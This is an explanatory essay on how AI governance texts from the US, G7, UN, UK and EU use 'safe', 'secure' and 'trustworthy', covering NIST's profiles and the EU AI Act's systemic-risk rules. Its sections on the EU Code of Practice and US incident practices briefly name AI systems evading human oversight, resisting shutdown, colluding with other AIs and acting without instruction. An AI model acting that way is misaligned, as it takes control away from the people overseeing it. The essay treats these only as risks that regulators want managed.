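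The United Nations used the same three words with a different meaning. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The draft of that resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines the phrase as a whole and only for non-military systems. Under this definition, the systems are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. None of these nine attributes concerns attacks or weapons, although a later paragraph encourages investment in security. The definition is close to the HLEG guidelines but gives more prominence to sustainable development.

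The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" names three overlapping goals in the US commitments but a single goal in the UN resolution. Under NIST's definitions, it is partly redundant, because safety and security are components of trustworthiness.

### From Hiroshima to Paris

A legal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), traces the UN's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The White House had already used the phrase for the July commitments. The G7 published principles with the same wording on the day Biden signed the order.

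The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is meant to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide" but does not define these terms. A companion text, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, available from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, recognises that organisations have different needs regarding "the safety, security, and trustworthiness of AI". This wording suggests that the three are separate properties.

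Most of the G7's eleven principles describe procedures. Developers should test their systems before and after release, watch for misuse, share information about incidents, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. They should also report the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" instead of a single intended purpose. A developer can follow these procedures without knowing what its customers will do with the model, which makes them easier to apply to a general-purpose model than NIST's definition of validity. However, the G7 set no minimum level of performance for models.

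Two days later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they agreed that AI should be safe, "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Safety is the main goal in this sentence, and trustworthiness describes how to achieve it. The signatories saw particular safety risks in the most capable general-purpose models, which could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". One reason they gave was that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

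Excluding its title and list of signatories, the declaration uses "safe" or "safety" 15 times, "trustworthy" twice and "fairness" once. It never uses "secure", and "security" appears only in "food security" and as part of "cybersecurity". These counts are a crude measure of emphasis, because a word in the name of a summit counts as much as one in a statement of principle. They also don't reflect changes in a word's meaning, as has happened with "security".

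The next summits used other combinations of terms. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The title of the leaders' declaration, *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), keeps "safe" but has "innovative" and "inclusive" where the G7 had "secure" and "trustworthy". The leaders also called for cooperation to protect democratic values, human rights and privacy, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

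The Paris summit of February 2025 no longer had "safety" in its name. The text prepared for adoption there, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" in one of its priorities, after "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries signed the statement, that the United States and the United Kingdom did not, and that discussion of AI risks was sidelined. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

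### Renaming the institutes

Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the first in the world and that its job was to test AI for safety and do research. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would prioritise risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle also said its work would not change.

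On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the old institute was meant to develop standards for transparency, robustness and reliability, three terms from the property lists. The new centre was to strengthen American competitiveness and guard against foreign threats. By March 2026 its five focus areas were AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

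In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises it on measurement. Six task groups remained under the new name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One works on chemical and biological security, and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools.

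On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies need not revise older documents and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

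Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. The order gives the term the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The CV classifier is therefore "super intelligence" in US government language. The change makes federal documents harder to read, because a term once used only for the most extreme systems now covers all AI systems.

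The renamed centre's duties are narrower than its new name suggests. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists improving the security of AI systems and measuring capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards.

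Much of the testing nevertheless continued. In 2026 the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that, after the order on "super intelligence", the centre also helped write voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine human oversight. These practices returned to control over AI systems, one of the two concerns at Bletchley, as part of incident response.

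### "Trustworthy" in Brussels and Singapore

The European Commission kept the older term, "trustworthy AI". When enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, called the Act "a clear, risk-based and durable framework for trustworthy AI" and warned that the most advanced models create risks "on an entirely new scale" (Verdict). She uses the term to cover both a chatbot that tells users it is a machine and a frontier model that could help someone make a weapon.

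The EU's rules resemble American priorities more in their timing than in their wording. The extra duties for models with systemic risk are already enforceable, while the rules for high-risk systems, which are closest to the HLEG guidelines, have been postponed.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities uses "trustworthy" for work on frontier safety. Written by Yoshua Bengio and others, it came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and was published that May. It describes safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure, and divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Development includes specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification, and verifying that it behaves accordingly. Research on stopping a model from pursuing unintended aims therefore counts as work on trustworthiness.

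NIST treats safety as one part of trustworthiness, whereas the Singapore Consensus treats trustworthiness as one part of safety. Documents can therefore use the same terms but have different overall goals, and a regulator who compared policies by the terms in their titles would miss the difference.

### New risks, politics and experts

The new vocabulary may reflect new risks, a change of politics, or the influence of different experts.

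The argument that new risks drove this shift rests mainly on the texts of 2023. The model-specific White House commitments apply only to models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Bletchley signatories also focused their concern on the most capable models. Such models can do harm without malfunctioning, so an official worried about pathogens would have found little to test for in the lists of properties in trustworthy AI frameworks. Evaluators can also test for a specific danger without knowing a model's intended purpose.

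New risks explain why "safe" and "secure" became more common in 2023 better than they explain why "safe" later became less common. Evidence of danger remained in 2025, when the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name, and the Paris signatories had the same evidence as those at Bletchley.

Politics explains more of the American changes. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in his first week back in office, and Lutnick presented the institute's new name as a break with regulation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of June 2026, praises the removal of constraints on developers while acknowledging that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. "Security" suits a government that wants to oversee dangerous capabilities without appearing to regulate business. The British case is harder to explain this way. A Labour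 government chose the same word nearly four months before the US renaming, without Lutnick's hostility to regulation. It may have wanted to stay close to Washington, but it could also have believed that "security" better described the institute's existing work.

The third explanation is that different people wrote the texts. Academics, business people and civil society groups wrote the HLEG guidelines. The Bletchley Declaration uses the language of researchers who study how AI might escape control ("alignment with human intent"), and the White House commitments use a term from security work ("insider threat"). CAISI now works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

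The UN resolution is the best evidence that the people involved affect how the terms are defined. The United States led the work on it eight months after announcing the company commitments, and used the same three words, "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the negotiations now included states that cared about access to technology and economic development, and the new definition included sustainable development. This doesn't prove that the experts caused the change in language, because governments choose whom to consult. A government that cares most about national security will ask security officials for advice and then adopt their vocabulary.

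Each explanation most plausibly accounts for a different part of the shift. Worry about frontier models made "safe" and "secure" prominent in 2023, and who took part shaped what each text included. The new US administration then dropped "safety" and narrowed "security" to threats against the nation.

### What happened to fairness and rights

| Text | Leading words | Fairness and rights |
|---|---|---|
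| US company commitments, July 2023 | Safety, security, trust | Bias under both safety and trust, privacy under trust |
| G7 principles for developers, October 2023 | Safe, secure, trustworthy | Fairness and human rights in the preamble, harmful bias in a note on data |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safe | Named among the issues to address, but not in the agenda for frontier AI |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Safe, secure, trustworthy | Human rights in the definition, with a separate paragraph on discrimination |
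| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safe, innovative, inclusive | Human rights and privacy among the aims of cooperation |
| CAISSI's duties, 2026 | Security | Neither |

Fairness lost prominence gradually. The G7 mentioned it in the preamble but in none of the twelve principles for all AI actors, although it encouraged those actors to read the earlier text. The UN resolution goes much further, calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. When the Assembly adopted it, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke of a "full spectrum of risk", from catastrophe for all humanity to harms such as bias.

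The Trump administration kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes an order of July 2025 that bars the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Bias in this sense is a slant in the model's output. A slant in political answers and a higher error rate for women need different tests, and a model could pass either test and fail the other.

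The voluntary accord that Trump and several technology executives signed in September 2026 shows how far policy had shifted towards security. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models, commission outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the results. The accord singles out safeguards for cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised access. The article does not mention bias, privacy or labels for AI-generated content, all of which companies had promised to address in 2023. However, the accord asks for more on alignment and outside assessments than the 2023 commitments did.

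The narrower focus is easier to defend for one institute than for a whole policy. An institute with limited staff can reasonably concentrate on tests that nobody else can run. Testing whether a model helps with nerve agents requires classified knowledge and access to the model before release, whereas universities can study bias in public products and courts can enforce discrimination law against employers. But somebody still has to run the other tests. CAISI could examine the model behind the recruiter's chatbot for months without discovering that the chatbot overlooks suitable women. A rejected applicant could sue the employer, but she would first have to suspect that the chatbot had treated her differently.

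## How the NIST Generative AI Profile adapts the trustworthiness characteristics

In its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, NIST tried to adapt its seven trustworthiness characteristics to chatbots and image generators. The AI RMF provides for such profiles.

### What a profile is

The AI RMF groups the outcomes an organisation should reach into four functions. Under Measure 2.5, for example, the organisation should show that its system is valid and reliable. A profile applies these outcomes to a particular setting, application or technology, based on the organisation's legal duties, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, 2024) does this for generative models in every industry.

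President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the profile, and a public working group helped shape it. The group considered governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where a text or image came from and who has altered it. In an earlier draft, NIST credited the group with identifying the risks.

The final profile names twelve risks and suggests 212 actions. About a third of the actions are labeled "information integrity", the risk for which content provenance matters most, and only four are labeled "environmental". These proportions probably reflect the group's brief more than the size of the risks. NIST included only risks for which there was evidence at the time and left out "speculative risks" that more advanced systems might bring.

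### Twelve risks and seven characteristics

After describing each risk, NIST lists the characteristics it considers relevant, without giving reasons. A dot marks each of these tags.

| Risk | Valid and reliable | Safe | Secure and resilient | Accountable and transparent | Explainable and interpretable | Privacy-enhanced | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | | • | | | • | | |
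| Confabulation | • | • | | | • | | • |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | | • | • | | | | |
| Data privacy | | • | • | • | | • | |
| Environmental impacts | | • | | • | | | |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | • | | | | | | • |
| Human-AI configuration | • | • | | • | • | • | • |
| Information integrity | • | • | | • | • | | |
| Information security | • | • | • | | | • | |
| Intellectual property | | | | • | | • | • |
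| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | | • | | | | • | • |
| Value chain and component integration | • | • | • | • | • | • | • |
| Number of risks | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Some tags are easy to understand, such as "safe" for environmental damage, because NIST's definition of safety includes the environment. But ten of the twelve risks have the "safe" tag, so it does little to distinguish them. None of the seven characteristics covers ownership, and copyright infringement is tagged under accountability, privacy and fairness.

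### Four hard cases

The CBRN risk is that a model makes it easier to obtain the knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "safe" tag reflects the danger to life, but it doesn't identify what goes wrong, since the risk can arise without the model failing. The "explainable and interpretable" tag is puzzling because the description of the risk never mentions explanations. It may refer to the danger that a model explains a procedure to someone without training, in which case better explanations would increase the risk. The tags don't show whether a developer should want more or less of a characteristic. The absence of "secure and resilient" is equally odd, because NIST's account of resilience covers misuse.

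In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. That assessment is now dated, since Zhang and colleagues later found that models from 2025 made beginners about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. NIST's suggested actions are less dated. They include writing a test plan before building a highly capable model, involving national security specialists, checking how the system handles requests about weapons, and having a plan to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable.

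The tags fit confabulation better, which is NIST's term for confidently stated falsehoods, or what most people call hallucinations. A false statement is a failure of validity. A false summary of a patient's records can lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, so confabulation is also a safety problem. Explainability is relevant because a model may also invent reasoning or citations that seem to justify a wrong answer. Only the fairness tag has no counterpart in the description. NIST adds in a footnote that invented content can be what a user wants from an image generator, so even here a tester must know how the model is being used to tell whether an output is a failure.

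Human-AI configuration covers poor relationships between people and systems. Users may treat a chatbot as a person, become emotionally entangled with it, trust it too much or refuse to use a good tool. The profile tags this risk with six trustworthiness characteristics, but these describe a system, while the risk arises between the system and its user. NIST attributes growing over-reliance partly to the technology's "increasing reliability", so one of the six characteristics can make the risk worse. The closest match, human agency and oversight, is only on the European list, which is probably why NIST tagged the risk with nearly all of its own characteristics.

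Value-chain integration concerns third-party parts, such as datasets, software libraries and trained models, that nobody downstream has vetted. The Generative AI Profile tags this risk with all seven trustworthiness characteristics. The tags are accurate, since a borrowed model can be wrong, biased, insecure or leaky, but tagging a risk with every characteristic gives no guidance. The firm whose recruiter uses a chatbot would learn more from the profile's suggested actions, which include adding a contract clause that lets the firm evaluate its supplier's processes and reassessing the model before using it for anything the initial tests did not cover. A small firm may not have the bargaining power to obtain such a clause.

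### From tag to test

Suppose a law firm wants to manage confabulation in an assistant that answers legal questions. The firm can follow the "valid and reliable" tag to Measure 2.5, where one of the six actions is to verify the sources and citations in the system's output before release and during use.

The firm could put 300 of its past questions to the assistant and check all 1,200 citations in the answers. If 24 refer to cases that do not exist and 60 to real cases that don't support the claim, the error rate is 84 ÷ 1,200 = 7%. If those 84 citations are spread over 57 answers, 19% of answers contain at least one, which is the more useful figure for a lawyer who relies on whole answers. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for deployment but gives no numbers, so the firm has to decide whether 19% is too high.

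Another action is to check whether the measure captures the intended concept. A citation check only partly does, because an answer that misstates the law without citing anything would pass. The firm would also have to compare some answers with ones it knows are correct, as NIST suggests under Map 2.3. The firm can do this because, unlike the developer of the underlying model, it knows what its lawyers ask.

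The profile tags confabulation with fairness, yet none of the five actions under Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, carries the confabulation label. The firm could compare error rates for questions in English and Spanish, but NIST does not suggest this for confabulation.

Measure 2.5 to 2.11 correspond to the seven characteristics, so the same check can be done for every tag. If the tags had guided the choice of actions, each tagged risk should have at least one action under the matching heading. This is true of 25 of the 43 tags (58%), compared with 12 of the 41 combinations that NIST did not tag (29%). The tags are therefore somewhat informative, though nine of the 25 matches are for "safe". One strange gap is under the privacy heading, where one of the three actions is to test whether a model reveals personal information, yet none of the three has the data privacy label. NIST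 lists privacy precautions under other headings, so a missing label does not show that it omitted the precaution.

### Whether the list stretched

The seven trustworthiness characteristics arguably still work well for generative AI. NIST matched every risk in the profile to at least two of them and did not have to add an eighth. They also still organise much of the testing, since the headings under the Measure function come from them.

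Users have also defended the framework, and one expert has praised the profile, but neither singled out the trustworthiness characteristics. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to keep the framework's core structure and functions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They valued the "common language" it provides. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert named Newman, who found the profile "more clear and comprehensive in many instances".

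The rival judgement is that the risks, rather than the characteristics, now determine what the Profile recommends. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, not with characteristics. It says that Section 3 and Appendix B map the risks to the characteristics, but Section 3 maps actions to risks, and Appendix B is a list of references. Deleting all 43 characteristic tags would not change any suggested action. Even the subcategory about building the characteristics into an organisation's policies has an action on evaluating "risk-relevant capabilities". NIST also offers another way to sort most of the risks, into malfunctions, misuse by people, and harm to society or the environment, which is close to the scheme that Bengio and colleagues use.

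The second judgement is more accurate, at least for harms that can occur without the system failing. The characteristics are still useful as headings for tests of how a system fails, as the law firm's example shows, but they provide little guidance for cases where a model gives correct help to the wrong person.

### Starting from the threat

NIST drafted a different kind of guidance for that problem. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) covers broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The US AI Safety Institute published the second draft in January 2025. The draft sets seven objectives for developers: identify the risk of misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse, and disclose how they manage the risk.

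The developer starts before training by writing threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and what the harm would be. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a hospital. It has to find staff names, write convincing emails, build a fake login page, move through the hospital's network and lock its files. A language model would help with the emails and perhaps with moving through the network.

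The developer then estimates the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what the group could already do. If the group can break into ten of 100 hospitals with existing tools and 14 with the model, the marginal risk is the extra four. If the group always fails at locking the files, better emails may add no risk of extortion. According to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST gave marginal risk more emphasis in the second draft, after comments from more than 70 experts. It also added long appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. The Generative AI Profile covers these kinds of misuse with two tags and some 30 actions scattered over four functions.

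This approach partly avoids the problem of intended purpose, because there are far fewer ways to cause a disaster than to use a chatbot. But NIST still lists the models' generality first among the challenges of managing misuse, because a developer may not foresee every harmful use. Testers may also lack an attacker's time, skill or equipment, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. The draft therefore recommends starting with cheap tests that can show a model lacks a dangerous capability, and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It also recommends allowing for the advantages real attackers may have over testers.

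AI 800-1 could not replace the property lists because it covers only deliberate misuse. A chatbot that overlooks suitable women or invents a patient's diagnosis is outside its scope, and NIST refers developers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile for such risks. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

### The AI RMF in late 2026

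In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF, in NIST's summary, "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST confirms on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that it is revising version 1.0, but no new text seems to have appeared by November 2026.

Misinformation, diversity and climate change are not among the seven trustworthiness characteristics, so the list could survive the revision intact. The Generative AI Profile would lose more if NIST removed these subjects from it too. Misinformation is central to the risk it calls information integrity, carbon emissions are central to environmental impacts, and several actions recommend diverse teams. Part of the material on misinformation would probably remain under another name. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026)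 shows that the same plan asked the agency to consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfakes into a formal guideline.

On 16 December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile. It is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate guide to protecting computer systems, but it also builds on the AI RMF, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. The draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, its tables describe what AI changes and propose a priority from 1 to 3.

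The Generative AI Profile puts attacks *on* a model and attacks *with* a model under "information security" and gives both the same four tags. The Cyber AI Profile separates them, which is more useful to an organisation because they call for different defences. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the Cyber AI Profile as the standard of proper care, although it is voluntary and unfinished. In May 2026 NIST aimed to publish the next draft that summer, together with sets of security measures tailored to AI systems, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

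In July 2026, NIST presented the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

NIST still uses the older vocabulary. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a new AI RMF profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", meant for operators of essential services. In slides, NIST official Schlenoff mentions plans for further guidance to help federal agencies use the framework. The characteristics should fit critical infrastructure more easily than generative AI, because an electricity company that uses AI to forecast demand can compare each forecast with the demand that followed.

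## Systemic risk in the EU rules for general-purpose models

NIST adapted its seven characteristics to generative AI by linking them to a list of risks. For the most capable general-purpose models, EU legislators wrote separate rules based on a single concept, systemic risk, rather than adapting the seven requirements of the HLEG guidelines in the same way.

### The legal definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence with four parts:

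- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a harm that a small chatbot could cause just as easily does not count.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act is largely a law about products, and EU product law exists to keep the common market working.
- The impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
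- The harm can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and those that use them.

A model that helps beginners make a pathogen would probably meet all four conditions if less advanced models could not give the same help. ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host had embezzled money would not meet all four, because much weaker models also generate false accusations. A model that ranks women's CVs too low is harder to classify. It affects a fundamental right, and the bias can spread to every employer that uses a product built on the model, but weak models are biased too.

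The definition does not depend on what the provider intends the model to do or whether the model works properly, so it also covers a criminal's use of a model that works properly.

### Which models the rules cover

The Commission can assess a model's capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools. Article 51(2) of the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

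For a typical language model, developers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

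A notice in EU Reporter (2025) equates models that pose systemic risks with those above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the number only creates a presumption. A provider whose model meets it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
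- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, duration and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

### Whether compute is a fair proxy for risk

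Compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. It also doesn't depend on how the provider describes the model, unlike a product's intended purpose, which the provider can change by rewriting the instructions.

Critics attack the threshold from opposite sides. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety think it will cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, they explain that they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* objects that the threshold misses dangerous models. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could pose a systemic risk if somebody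 trained it further to produce manipulative content at scale. (ALLAI attributes the presumption to the Commission's guidelines, but it is in the Act itself.)

Both criticisms can be right, because the threshold is a fixed number while the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, and the leading developers triple their compute every year. A leading model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. In three years, a developer could build an equally capable one with 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. The leading models would by then take about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. The presumption would cover many unremarkable models between the threshold and that level, but not the model trained with 5 × 10²⁴.

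Under the Act's definition, the copy is correctly left out because it is three years behind the leading models. But it could still help somebody make a weapon. The argument for ignoring it is that it adds little risk if better models are already available. The Code uses similar reasoning when it exempts a provider from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model. The argument fails if the better models have safeguards and the older one does not.

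Compute therefore works better as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of how dangerous it is. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, letting providers contest the presumption quickly, and exploring thresholds based on capabilities. Raising the threshold would address the drafters' complaint but worsen the problem ALLAI raised.

### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to every general-purpose model. Providers must:

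- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the amount of testing in some detail but leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the provider. ALLAI expects companies that sign the voluntary Code to face fewer audits and simpler information requests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so both have to show in other ways that they comply with the rules covered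 by the parts they did not sign.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Signatories write a framework that sets out how they manage systemic risk. Before releasing a model, they carry out a full assessment in four steps.

They begin by identifying risks. The provider lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then considers which of them are systemic. Whatever it concludes, it must include four specified risks:

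- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

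For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. It then analyses the risk by testing the model, gathering information such as incident records and expert opinion, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests must include open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of questions would not reveal unexpected behaviour.

Next, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each specified risk, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures.

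Suppose a provider tests a model on 50 simulated company networks, and its framework puts any model that breaks into at least 20 of them without help in a higher tier. The model breaks into 17. With earlier models, outside users eventually achieved about 25% more than the provider's own testers. The corrected estimate is 17 × 1.25, or about 21, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the higher tier.

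If the risks are unacceptable, the provider has to reduce them and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It could filter dangerous requests, give access only to vetted customers, secure the model against theft or withhold it. In the cyber example, it might offer the full capabilities only to security companies.

The provider reports the results to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the provider sends an interim report. The Code requires a report on each model, but the office does not have to approve it before the release. ALLAI therefore overstates the problem when it complains that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment.

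ALLAI mainly objects to the idea of acceptable systemic risk. It considers all systemic risks unacceptable and does not think that companies should set the risk tiers for their own products. Rejecting all systemic risk is hard to apply as a rule, because any highly capable model carries some chance of large-scale harm, and the rule would ban the whole class of models the Act is meant to regulate. The objection to companies setting their own tiers is stronger, because a provider that wants to release a model has an interest in which risks count as acceptable, and the Code does not set that threshold. ALLAI also asks providers to show what public benefit justifies the risk, which the Code does not require.

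### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Providers consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as possible sources of risk. The Code lists 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber skills, long-term planning and evading human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, or tendencies, including misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and colluding with other AI systems. Affordances come from how a model is configured and the context it operates in, such as its access to tools, how it is released and how closely people supervise it.

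An agent that can break into computers is more dangerous if it tends to exceed its instructions, and even more dangerous if it also has internet access. A provider can reduce the risk by removing the relevant knowledge from the training data, training the model to stay within its task, or disconnecting it from the internet. A buyer who knows only that the model is accurate and robust cannot tell which of these steps the provider has taken.

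Some of the older properties reappear as sources of risk. Hallucination and unreliability are among the propensities, and a lack of explainability is among the other sources. They matter here only if they could contribute to large-scale harm. A model that often gets historical dates wrong does poorly by the HLEG's standard of accuracy, but its provider would have little to report under this chapter.

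### Comparison with the seven HLEG requirements

| HLEG requirement | Kept in the Safety and Security chapter | Moved to other duties | Dropped for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Loss of control and harmful manipulation | Oversight of particular uses, under the high-risk rules | Helping people make informed decisions |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, safeguards that resist jailbreaks, plans for incidents | Accuracy, under the high-risk rules | A required level of accuracy for the model |
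| Privacy and data governance | Privacy as an example of a risk to consider | Data protection law, and data quality under the high-risk rules | A quality standard for training data |
| Transparency | Reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Documentation, labels on AI content, explanations of some decisions | Explanations of the model's outputs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Discrimination as an example of a risk, bias as a propensity | Discrimination law and the high-risk rules | Accessibility |
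| Societal and environmental well-being | Harm to society and the environment as risks to consider | Energy use, in the technical documentation | The aim of benefiting people |
| Accountability | Named managers, external evaluators, incident reports | Complaints to authorities, liability law | Redress for the people harmed |

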